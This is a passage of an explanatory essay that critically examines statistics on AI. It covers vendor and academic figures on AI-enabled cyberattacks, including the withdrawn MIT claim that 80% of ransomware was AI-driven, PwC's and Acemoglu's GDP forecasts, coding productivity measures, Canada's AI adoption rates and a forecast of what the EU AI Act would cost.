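Investigators can often work out what an attacker did inside a network, but they can rarely tell how the attacker prepared. A phishing email written by a language model can look just like one written by a fluent human, and code contains few reliable signs of who or what wrote it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations, but left open whether AI had increased the overall scale or severity of attacks. Most of the evidence came from incident reports and threat intelligence, which "rarely allow for confident attribution". Better detection or something unrelated to AI could also explain a rise in reported attacks.

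The review's table of threats shows how much judgement this takes. One source reported a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025. The reviewers thought AI had very likely contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes, because it is capable of producing them and several sources had caught attackers using it. The same source reported an 87% rise in ransomware and other destructive attacks, but the reviewers thought AI's contribution to these was limited. Their reasoning is sensible, but it can't be used to calculate how much of either rise was due to AI.

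Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use does harm. US data on self-driving cars let the team separate these. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the distance driven rose from roughly 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. Nobody has an equivalent of miles driven for cyberattacks, because it would require counting all the attacks that failed or went unnoticed. The team therefore declined to say whether AI-enabled breaches at large financial firms were rising or falling.

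The definition of "AI-enabled" causes as much trouble as the definition of an attack. Mengesha and colleagues included any use of AI to support an attack, so they assumed that practically every sophisticated attack on the financial sector qualified. According to the Safety Report, published in February 2026, AI was not known to have carried out any real attack from start to finish. The share of attacks that "used AI" in 2025 could therefore be close to 100% or close to zero, depending on the definition. Vendors' figures fall in between, but figures such as IBM's one in four malicious breaches, or the 80% of ransomware attacks in a paper from MIT and the vendor Safe Security, mean little without their definitions.

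### What an AI developer can add

AI developers can see what attackers ask their models to do, which investigators can't. For its 2026 report, Verizon used data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on 793 "threat actors" who had broken Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the median attacker had asked for help with about 15 of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking methods, and the most extreme cases reached 40 to 50. Verizon still concluded that AI's main effect was to automate and scale up already well-known techniques.

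*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's later and fuller analysis, covered 832 banned accounts. Anthropic states that it banned more accounts than this and chose those with enough detail for a thorough assessment. This probably raises the median, because someone who asked one question before losing access would leave little to assess. The data also exclude anyone Anthropic failed to catch and attackers who ran freely downloadable models on their own machines.

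Everyone in the dataset had used AI, so the dataset can't show what share of attackers use it. Some readers seem to have taken such a share from Verizon's report anyway. The report found that about 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability. The law firm Mintz gives the figure this way, with no mention of AI, in *2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). But Hackread, in the headline of its *Verizon DBIR* article, credited AI with helping hackers in 31% of recent breaches. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, made a similar connection in the headline *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). Both headlines appear to merge the 31% with Verizon's separate discussion of AI.

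### How vendor figures enter risk models

Academic researchers also use vendors' figures, often because they have nothing else. Murray and colleagues modeled nine kinds of cyberattack to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Each model multiplies four things: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The team used data from news media, police, government agencies and vendors to first estimate these for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help.

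One ransomware model shows how this bias arises. The researchers who built it wanted to know how many skilled criminal teams break into small and medium-sized companies through software vulnerabilities, then both lock and steal the data.

| Step | Basis | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals or teams working with ransomware gangs | Assumed sizes for eight gangs, based partly on one gang's known size | 700 |
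| Skilled teams of about ten people | Assumed to be about a third | 200 |
| Teams attacking companies of the right size | 40%, close to a figure from the vendor Kovrr | 80 |
| Teams that both lock and steal data | 40%, from a news site | 32 |
| Teams that get in through software vulnerabilities | 29%, from the vendor Sophos | About 10 |

Several of these inputs are unreliable. For the fourth step, the team chose 40% as the most directly usable number. It had also found sources that put data theft in 83%, 93% and 96% of ransomware cases. These don't measure quite the same thing, but using 90% would have more than doubled the result. The model also treats the Sophos and Kovrr figures as shares of attackers, though they describe shares of attacks or victims. If most attackers use several ways of breaking in, far more than 29% of them will sometimes exploit a vulnerability.

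Murray and colleagues are open about this uncertainty. They give a range for every input, including 1 to 40 for the number of teams. Three ways of estimating how many attacks a team attempts each year gave 150, 350 and 400, and they chose 200, with a range of 75 to 500. They then ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from these ranges to see how much the total could vary. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each of the nine starting models. To estimate what AI would change, they used nine experts for the ransomware model and language models simulating experts for the other eight. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest using the results to compare risks and set priorities.

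As with the Australian estimates of heroin users, a critic can change any assumption. But the ranges mostly reflect the doubts of the team and its experts. If most of the sources are biased in the same direction, the whole range will be too high or too low.

The team takes its baseline from roughly the previous two or three years of data and assumes that AI hardly helped attackers in that period, but vendors were reporting AI-enabled attacks at the time. If the vendors were right, the baseline already includes some of AI's effect, and the models will understate how much AI adds.

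Other papers treat industry figures less cautiously. *RCVaR* (2023) uses industry reports to estimate what cyberattacks cost. It notes that the reports give only mean values and that some costs come from undisclosed pricing methods, but argues that the large number of interviews makes a strong skew unlikely. More interviews reduce random error but can't correct a bias that all the interviews share.

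*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate advanced AI, cites CrowdStrike's 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" as evidence of accelerating harm. As worded, that figure includes all attacks by groups that use AI, whether or not they used it in a given attack. If a group that carries out many attacks starts using a chatbot to translate its emails, the figure might then include all of its attacks.

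### When vendors' data deserve trust

The best defence of vendors is that they have data nobody else has. Maschmeyer and colleagues, who are critical of vendors, say that vendors' reports are by far the largest source on cyber conflict and often the only one. Most of the public evidence about Stuxnet, the first malware known to have caused physical damage, came from vendors. Lindsay used that evidence in 2013 to argue that cyberwarfare was generally beyond lone hackers and small groups of amateurs, so vendors' data helped to counter a fear that would have been good for their business.

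This defence works when the vendor claims only what it can observe. A vendor is well placed to say that a group exists, that attackers have used a certain technique, or that at least 200 of its customers suffered an attack. It can also report a trend if it follows the same customers with the same definition and equally good detection. Publishing technical evidence strengthens such claims because outsiders can find what the vendor left out, as Maschmeyer and colleagues did with the Tibetan domain name in Trend Micro's report.

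A vendor's exclusive data doesn't justify extending its figure to all companies or all attacks. The data can't show how the vendor's customers differ from everyone else, and a figure based on exclusive data is harder for outsiders to check. A vendor that wants people to rely on such a figure could let independent researchers examine the data in confidence.

Security companies may not always be the only source of such data. Large financial firms must report certain breaches to the authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues think those authorities may already have enough information to answer the question that Verizon's data could not.

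## The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two people from the vendor Safe Security released a working paper, a draft that no journal has reviewed, subtitled *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. Journalists and other vendors repeated the 80% for months. Then security researchers criticized the figure, and MIT took the paper down. The paper contains most of the numbers behind the figure, so anyone can retrace the calculation.

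### How the paper reached 80%

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,811 ransomware attacks and attributes 2,272 of them (80.83%) to eight criminal groups that it labels as AI users.

| Group | Attacks | What the paper cites for the group |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web article predicting AI-driven attacks in 2025 |
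| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Blog post by the vendor Darktrace on detecting the group |
| DragonForce | 84 | Page by the vendor Halcyon on one attack |
| FunkSec | 74 | Report by the vendor Check Point on the group's alleged use of AI |
| Total | 2,272 | |

The paper labels the 2,811 as "total recorded ransomware events", but the figure almost certainly omits some recorded attacks. A later table gives yearly counts for ten groups, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. Two of the ten, Play with 340 attacks and Medusa with 199, are not among the eight groups counted in the 80.83%. That percentage therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of attacks by ten groups that the researchers had selected. The table's heading describes all ten as "AI associated", and on that basis the share should have been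 100%.

Many more than ten groups were active. S-RM, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, dealt with 58 ransomware groups in 2024 and 67 in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). The ten in the table probably include most of the largest, but adding the others would increase the total number of attacks and reduce the eight groups' share. If the ten groups carried out half of all attacks, for example, that share would fall from 80.83% to about 40%, even if the eight groups used AI in every attack.

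The paper also contains some careless errors. One table gives ALPHV 189 attacks and BlackBasta 155, but the text above it and the ten-group table swap the two numbers. The paper also dates the 2,811 attacks both to 2024 and to 2023–2024. 2024 alone appears to be correct, because the ten groups' attacks in the yearly table add up to 5,562 over both years. These errors barely affect the result, since the eight groups' share over both years would be 81.5%, but they suggest that nobody checked the draft closely.

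### From a group that uses AI to an attack that AI drove

Even with the right total, this method could only show how many attacks the eight groups carried out. The researchers labelled a group as an AI user and then counted all its attacks, without recording whether AI played a part in each one. This is especially doubtful for a group like LockBit, which rents its software to other criminals who carry out the attacks in their own ways. If one of them writes emails with a chatbot, that is very weak evidence that AI was used in the other 814 attacks.

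In the body of the paper, the researchers attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI". In the executive summary, this becomes "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", so the claim had changed before any journalist saw it.

The evidence for labelling the groups is also thin. The four government advisories cover 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three-quarters. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) writes them to tell defenders how a group breaks in and what traces it leaves. Siegel and colleagues cite them as overviews of the groups and don't quote or describe anything in them about AI. CISA first published the advisories on LockBit and ALPHV in 2023, so they would be weak evidence about attacks in 2024 in any case. The article on Akira is a prediction about the following year.

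Only FunkSec's cited source has a title that describes the group as already using AI, and that title includes the word "alleged". Counting only FunkSec's attacks would give a share of 2.6% (74 of 2,811), which shows how much the result depends on which groups are labelled as AI users. But 2.6% isn't a reliable estimate either, because it keeps the same faulty total, assumes that FunkSec used AI in every attack, and treats the other groups as non-users only because the paper didn't document their use.

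The researchers also use the term "AI" very broadly. They describe WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as "AI-powered". They credit Emotet and Ryuk with "AI-like features", meaning guessing weak passwords and scanning for badly configured systems. Their example of AI setting ransoms is REvil, a gang that adjusted its demands to what a victim could afford, which a criminal can do without AI by reading the victim's financial records.

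Criminals automated attacks on a huge scale long before they had language models. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), the security researcher Marcus Hutchins estimates that an empty web server listening on commonly attacked ports would probably receive hundreds of thousands of automated hacking attempts a day. Some would still come from WannaCry, a ransomware worm released in 2017. If ordinary automation counted as AI, nearly all ransomware would have used AI for years, and the 80% figure would be too low.

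### How the claim spread

Siegel and Stuart Madnick direct a research group called Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan. At the group's members-only conference in May 2025, Madnick said that 80% of ransomware attacks were now AI-driven, according to the group's summary, *AI and Cybersecurity*. The original claim was about 2024. Vidit Baxi, a co-founder of Safe Security who co-wrote the paper, spoke at the conference on a panel that Siegel moderated.

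MIT Sloan then publicised the findings in an article on its website, and news outlets reported them. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the incidents "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". The two decimal places probably made the figure more convincing.

Another headline, TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, presents the remaining fifth as attacks without AI. That fifth consists of the 539 attacks by Play and Medusa, which the researchers had left off their list of AI users without showing that either group avoided AI.

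Readers had good reasons to trust the number. It came from an MIT paper with a sample of nearly 3,000 attacks and dozens of references. Checking it meant opening the references or adding up a column on page 17, and most people don't check an MIT paper that closely.

### Criticism and withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" that autumn. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes his complaint that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI "without any evidence". He said this description was also untrue, based on his own monitoring of many of the groups, and pointed out that Emotet had been gone for years. Hutchins said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology.

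Readers can easily confirm the complaint about evidence from the paper, but Beaumont's claim that the groups were not using AI is harder to judge because it depends on monitoring that outsiders can't see. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont cited incident responders' data showing that attackers still get in through stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Those data are good evidence of how attackers enter a network, but weaker evidence of whether AI helped someone find the unpatched device or write the malware.

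MIT Sloan removed the paper around the start of November 2025 and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel told reporters that the team was working as fast as possible on a new version. TechRadar quotes Siegel as saying that the paper's main points were that ransomware attackers were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. These points are reasonable, but the second implies that the paper had not measured the use of AI in ransomware.

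Critics also raised a possible conflict of interest. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which was funding the collaboration. The paper's title page discloses that two of the four authors were Safe Security staff, but it does not mention the board seats or the funding. Siegel's statement, as quoted by TechRadar, doesn't address them either. Safe Security also had a commercial interest in the paper's advice. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven measurement of cyber risk, citing a post on Safe Security's own blog about how the company is "transforming" the field.

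None of this shows that anyone distorted the figure on purpose, and the calculation would be just as flawed whoever had paid for it. The funding matters more because it gave the people involved little reason to look for mistakes that made the threat seem larger, so readers should have expected less checking from them.

MIT Sloan kept its web article but retitled it and removed the references to the paper. The new version, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church), still warns that attackers regularly use AI. In May 2026 it still carried an editor's note saying that the working paper "is being updated". *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet*, an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, had described the withdrawal as temporary.

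Other companies continued to use the number in their marketing after the paper was withdrawn. *The AI Paradox* (2025), a November 6 post by the technology company Expedient, attributes to "a recent MIT Sloan analysis" the claim that 80% of current ransomware attacks use AI. That wording omits Safe Security and presents the university as the only source.

TechRadar reported the withdrawal as prominently as it had reported the claim. Its article on the withdrawal says that "several outlets" had cited the paper but doesn't mention that TechRadar was one of them.

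### Whether later attacks prove the claim right

By late 2026, some ransomware attackers were making serious use of AI. That May, the vendor Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network. According to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the agents wrote malware and tested it against security products, each on its own virtual machine. They produced nearly 80 modules and more than 70 ways to avoid detection. The attacker later used the results to steal data and deploy ransomware. Sophos thought the methods were familiar, but the agents had cut weeks of work to days.

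In November, the vendor Bitdefender described an attack on European schools in which a human and an AI agent shared the work. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu calls it the first such case the company had investigated.

Sophos and Bitdefender provide much better evidence than the working paper. They describe particular attacks and what AI did in them, which vendors are well placed to report. But their evidence doesn't support the claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024, for two reasons.

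The first is timing, since what criminals did in 2026 can't show what other criminals did two years earlier with weaker models. If anything, the later cases count against the paper. Siegel and colleagues wrote that AI was already "automating entire attack sequences" with minimal human help. If such attacks had been normal since 2024, Bitdefender would probably have seen its first partly automated case of this kind before late 2026.

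The second reason is that neither report gives the share of attacks that involved AI. A few detailed cases show that such attacks happen, but they are compatible with AI playing a part in 5% of attacks or in 90%. Growth figures from vendors don't give a share either. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of AI-enabled attacks nearly doubled in a year. That rise would fit poorly with a starting share of 80% unless attacks of all kinds had also risen sharply, because a share of 80% can grow by only a quarter before it reaches 100%. But the figure appears to be CrowdStrike's 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", in which case the article repeats the working paper's mistake of treating all attacks by groups that use AI as attacks that use AI.

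Calculating the share of ransomware attacks that use AI would also require a definition of "use." A 2026 article in Lawfare describes two ransomware operations that use AI differently. INC/Lynx uses it to hack more often because fewer victims are paying, while FulcrumSec uses it to get more out of negotiations. Both would count as AI users in a table like the working paper's. But a company can respond to the first use by fixing vulnerabilities faster, which wouldn't help against a criminal who has already stolen its data and is using a chatbot to negotiate.

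The true share is still unknown and could be high, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the threat is small. Beaumont wrote in 2025 that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing", but anyone who took that as a lasting reassurance would have been badly prepared for the attacker that Sophos found six months later. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a round-up of research from August, describes a change in the speed and scale of attacks, with attackers still using methods that defenders already face.

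### The 84% that followed

In October 2026, a new figure seemed to confirm the old one. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* covers a survey for Semperis, which sells identity security and recovery products. The article's first sentence correctly describes the 84% as a share of surveyed victims, but the headline presents it as a share of attacks. A company that suffered five attacks, one involving AI, would count once towards the 84%.

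THE Journal's *Ransomware Attacks Move Beyond Enterprise Systems to Threaten Employees' Families* (2026) gives a more careful account. A polling firm questioned 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, all from organisations that ransomware had disrupted. 40% reported AI-based attacks, and 44% reported attacks that manipulated their organisation's own AI systems. The 84% figure is the sum of the two. Only the 40% resembles what the working paper claimed to measure, and it is half the paper's figure of 80%.

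Adding the two percentages is valid only if no organisation is in both groups. An organisation could easily suffer both kinds of attack, so either the survey allowed only one answer or the total counts some organisations twice.

Respondents also had to judge whether AI was involved, which even investigators often can't tell. The same problem affects the study reported in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026). To judge accurately whether AI made an attack more effective, a victim would need to know how the same attack would have gone without it.

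## How consultancies forecast AI's economic effects

In June 2017, PwC estimated that AI could make world output in 2030 up to 14% higher than it would otherwise be, a gain of up to $15.7 trillion in that year. Governments, companies and rival consultancies have continued to quote the figure. Readers can follow most of its derivation in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence*, a technical report PwC published in February 2018, so it isn't a mythical number in the strict sense. But the derivation depends heavily on judgement, which few people who quote the figure mention.

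### How PwC reached $15.7 trillion

World output was about $75 trillion in 2016. PwC first projected that it would reach $114 trillion by 2030 through growth in population, capital and technology at roughly historical rates. The $15.7 trillion is what new AI would add to this baseline.

PwC calculated that amount with a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations describing how households, companies and governments trade with one another. PwC's version covered seven regions and seven sectors. The modeller enters a change, such as a rise in output per worker, and the model calculates how prices, wages, trade and output would adjust. It doesn't calculate the size of the initial change, so PwC had to estimate that separately for productivity and for consumer products.

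Productivity accounts for $6.6 trillion of the gain. No data existed on how much AI each industry used, so PwC substituted the stock of software, databases, computer hardware and machinery per worker, using data mostly from 1997 to 2015. It estimated that a 1% increase in this stock went with 0.51% higher productivity in the United States, 0.94% in China and 0.21% in the United Kingdom. PwC then used its own earlier study of automation to estimate how much AI would be installed by 2030. It treated every job with more than a 70% predicted chance of automation as automated and assumed that companies would spend part of the saved wages on AI.

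The other $9.1 trillion comes from consumption, and the estimate of it starts with the "AI Impact Index". PwC and Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, collected about 300 of "the most attractive applications of AI", including some not yet in use. They scored each from 1 to 5 on several criteria, three of which entered the model: how much AI could personalise a product, improve its quality and save the customer time. A car that avoids accidents would score 5 for quality because it can save lives. Health, education and other services averaged 4.3 for personalisation, while energy, utilities and mining averaged 1.0.

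A score of 4.3 is not an economic quantity, so PwC had to convert the scores into one:

- For personalisation, it used a Deloitte survey in which consumers would pay an average of 25% more for personalised products. The survey covered things like clothing, holidays and soft drinks.
- For time, it used data from a sleep-tracking app to estimate how many waking hours people have. Time savings turned out to add almost nothing to the total.
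- For quality, it asked its own UK economists for the lowest effect that each score could reasonably represent.

In the model, better products alone add little to output. Most of the consumption gain comes later, when higher profits attract new companies, competition pushes prices down, and consumers can afford to buy more.

### The assumptions behind the result

That later step requires that new companies can enter markets as easily as they could in 2017. PwC acknowledged that they might not be able to if a few firms kept almost exclusive control of data. Much of the $9.1 trillion depends on this ease of entry, but PwC didn't test what would happen if entry became harder.

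PwC's projected productivity gain depends on AI affecting output much as computers and machinery did before 2016. PwC stated this condition and tried to separate the effect of technology from general growth in each industry. It also used every estimate, whether or not it was statistically significant, and replaced negative estimates with zero. Removing only negative errors this way raises the total, though only two of the published sector estimates were negative, and both were small.

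China matters more because it accounts for $7.0 trillion of the gain. PwC had no automation data for China and used South Korea's instead. It expected automation potential to be low in both countries, for different reasons. The largest gain for any sector in any region is $2.5 trillion, in Chinese manufacturing and construction. The estimated link between technology and productivity there was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

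PwC ran three sensitivity tests, which change an assumption to see how much the result moves.

| Scenario | What changes | Gain in 2030 | Share of baseline output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | | $15.7 trillion | 13.8% |
| Slow uptake | The AI use expected by 2030 arrives in 2040 | $11.2 trillion | 9.8% |
| Delayed revolution | Adoption starts later, then catches up | $14.2 trillion | 12.5% |
| Lower quality | AI improves product quality 35% less | $15.2 trillion | 13.3% |

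Two of the tests vary only the timing of AI's arrival. PwC didn't test changes to the index scores, the productivity estimates or the automation study because it considered them robust. None of the tests covers the case where companies adopt AI on schedule but gain less productivity from it than PwC expected, so $11.2 trillion, the lowest result PwC calculated, shouldn't be taken as a minimum.

The estimate could also be too low. PwC had too little data to model any use of AI in India, Africa or several other regions, and it left out technologies that nobody had thought of by 2017. The words "up to" are rather misleading, since $15.7 trillion is the result of the main scenario and PwC never calculated a maximum.

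Other consultancies made very different forecasts at about the same time. PwC's review of earlier work includes a 2016 study, funded by Facebook, in which Analysis Group estimated that AI's worldwide effect would total $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years. Accenture expected AI to make the US economy 35% larger by 2035, while PwC's figure for North America was 14.5% by 2030.

### PwC's 2025 scenarios

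PwC published a new forecast in April 2025. The headline of its press release, *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025), looks much like the old result, but the text also gives smaller gains for 2035 of 8% in a world with less trust and cooperation and 1% in a pessimistic scenario. The lowest published result is now about 7% of the highest, compared with about 70% in 2017.

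The old and new percentages may use different baselines. PwC equates the 15 points with one extra percentage point of growth a year, which over a decade would leave the economy only about 10% larger than otherwise. The 15 points are therefore probably a share of output at the start of the period, while the 14% in the older forecast was a share of output in 2030.

PwC's *Value in motion*, the methodology for the new forecast, describes a simulation of companies that use AI responsibly, typically or recklessly. About two-thirds of the companies have fully responsible practices in the best scenario, and about two-thirds do no more than the law requires in the worst. PwC's specialists supplied these shares. PwC set the strength of each link between factors by "T-shirt sizing", a scale from extra small to extra large in which each size is twice the one before, so an extra-large effect is 16 times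 an extra-small one.

The baseline also contains some rough adjustments. PwC cut expected growth by 20% everywhere to avoid counting AI twice, based on a 2011 publication. It then reduced output by a further 6.8% for climate damage, using a paper that *Nature* has since retracted. In December 2025 PwC added a note about the retraction and said that any revision would leave the relative size of the three scenarios unchanged. That is a fair answer for readers comparing the scenarios, but less so for those who want to know how large the economy will be.

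The new forecast therefore relies on judgement at least as much as the old one, but readers can now see how much the result depends on whether people trust AI and how companies use it. They could not see this from the $15.7 trillion figure, because no published version of the 2017 calculation assumed that AI, once adopted, would raise productivity less than PwC expected.

### Acemoglu's much lower estimate

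In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reached a far smaller number in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

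Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of tasks are exposed to AI and that companies would find it worthwhile to automate about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of about 27% in labour costs, or about 14.4% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66%. Output would grow somewhat more than productivity because companies would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate for GDP growth as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

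PwC's 14.5% for North America is about nine to thirteen times Acemoglu's figure. Part of the gap arises because Acemoglu's formula leaves out better and more varied products. Without its consumption gains, PwC's figure would be 6.7%, still at least four times Acemoglu's. Most of the rest probably comes from different assumptions about how much work AI would take over, and from PwC's use of all software and machinery as a stand-in for AI.

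Acemoglu's inputs have weaknesses too. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, a different technology from the language models that prompted the debate. The cost savings came from the chatbots and writing assistants of 2023, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks alone. Acemoglu argues that even 0.66% could be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Later tools have handled much harder tasks, which weakens that argument. The limit of "no more than 0.66%" also holds only if AI's effects consist of savings on particular tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a reply to the paper, points out that many other academic economists expect far larger effects, and it begins with the different ways AI could raise productivity. If AI speeds up scientific discovery, for example, most of the benefit would fall outside the formula.

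In *AI and Growth* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel applied Acemoglu's framework with other published estimates and got a median gain of about 0.68 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his. Acemoglu's method is still easier to check than PwC's. A critic who thinks AI will affect 20% of tasks instead of 4.6% can redo the calculation in a minute, while changing an assumption in PwC's forecast requires access to its model.

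### How the figure entered government documents

*Artificial Intelligence*, a report from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, states that AI "could be worth AU$22.17 trillion to the global economy by 2030". This matches US$15.7 trillion at about 71 US cents to the Australian dollar, roughly the exchange rate in 2019. The conversion turned a rough estimate into a number with four significant figures. The report kept "could" and the date but dropped the estimate's "up to".

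*Australia's AI Action Plan* was published in June 2021. A policy library's summary of the plan puts AI's possible contribution at "more than $20 trillion" by 2030. The Australian dollar had risen by then, so PwC's US$15.7 trillion was worth a little over A$20 trillion. That makes PwC the likely source, though the summary doesn't name one. The industry minister, Christian Porter, used the same words in a statement quoted in GovTech Review's *Government releases AI Action Plan*. PwC's "up to" had become "more than", which made an upper limit look like a lower one. The new wording still included "could" but omitted the comparison with a baseline.

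In an article on Nigeria's national AI strategy, BusinessDay kept PwC's name and "up to" but changed "could" to "will". It also gave the productivity share as $3 trillion. With the $9.1 trillion from consumption, that makes only $12.1 trillion, short of the forecast total, so anyone who added the two parts would have noticed the error. It is unclear whether the newspaper or the ministry introduced the error.

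PwC has also dropped qualifiers. *Gaining National Competitive Advantage through Artificial Intelligence*, its paper on national AI strategies, offers governments "an infusion of US$15.7 trillion" without "up to", although it describes the gain as potential. In the foreword to PwC's *AI in Nigeria*, the estimate follows a sentence about generative AI, which hardly existed as a product when PwC made its calculations. A joint report by an Indian business federation and Boston Consulting Group, a PwC competitor, describes AI as "poised to add nearly $15.7 trillion", according to The Free Press Journal's *AI likely to add $15.7 trillion to global GDP by 2030*.

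Newer forecasts have reached officials with even less information attached. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has told readers that AI and automation "are expected to generate up to $600 billion a year" for the country by 2030, without naming a source beside the claim. In a briefing for the US Congress, the Congressional Research Service (2026) credits "one investment manager" with an estimate that companies worldwide will spend an additional $7.5 trillion on AI infrastructure and other capital from 2026 through 2030. The estimate doesn't show what that spending will yield.

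### How the choice of measure changes the benefit

Even with good data about the past, estimates of AI's benefit depend on what researchers count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

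| What the researchers counted | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by a factor of 2.8, which is the 180% rise in coding activity that people usually quote, and releases rose by a factor of 1.3, or 30%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them.

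The researchers say this is because people still have to review, test and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. An elasticity below 1 means the two are mainly complements, so extra code is a poor replacement for a missing reviewer, and even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount. The same reasoning supports Acemoglu's caution about adding up savings on separate tasks.

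The two headline percentages cover slightly different sets of tools. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work unsupervised, because those agents can't release software directly. With the other tools alone, commits rose 140% and releases rose 30%. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) cites different figures from the same paper, 741% more code and 20% more releases, which apply only to agents that work alongside a developer.

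A company selling coding tools could therefore cite a 17-fold increase, while a sceptic could cite the same careful study to show no increase in use. Releases and use are more relevant to claims about economic growth than lines of code are, but neither measures the software's value. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for themselves, and some of the new apps may need more time to find users. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes another study, covering an earlier period, which estimated that AI had raised productivity by 3.6% by the end of 2024 and found that experienced programmers received all of the gain.

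### Canada's adoption rate

Figures on how many companies use AI vary in the same way. When Canada launched its AI strategy in June 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that only 12% of Canadian businesses were using AI, and the government set a target of 60%. The 12% figure was from 2025. Statistics Canada had published a newer figure of 19.2% days before the launch, as the law professor Michael Geist pointed out a month later in *Outdated Data and Dubious Comparisons*.

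The strategy also compared an 8% adoption rate among small and medium-sized Canadian businesses with 26% in Germany and 29% to 42% in the Nordic countries. The European rates included large companies and excluded those with fewer than ten employees, while the Canadian survey included businesses with as few as one employee. According to Geist, the sources for the European figures include warnings about such comparisons.

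Geist concludes that Canada is roughly in line with its peers because the average among OECD countries with data was 20.2%. But that average is for 2025, when Canada's rate was 12.2%. Canada may well have been behind that year, although the difference in company size could explain some of the gap. The government used an old number and a bad comparison, but its broader claim that Canada lagged could still be true.

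The wording of the question affects the result even more than the year does. Statistics Canada got 12% when it asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services. A business federation that asked about at least occasional use of generative AI got 45%, and the consultancy KPMG got 93% when it asked business leaders about AI in any form. KPMG's figure was already above Canada's 60% target when the target was set. Statistics Canada is also ending the survey that produced the 12%, and it won't publish business data from the replacement until 2027.

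### A forecast of what regulation would cost

Opponents of regulation produce forecasts with similar problems. In July 2021, three months after the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, the Center for Data Innovation published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* The Center is a think tank whose parent organisation has received funding from technology companies. The paper estimated that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. It also estimated that a small company with a turnover of €10 million that deployed a high-risk system could face costs of up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit.

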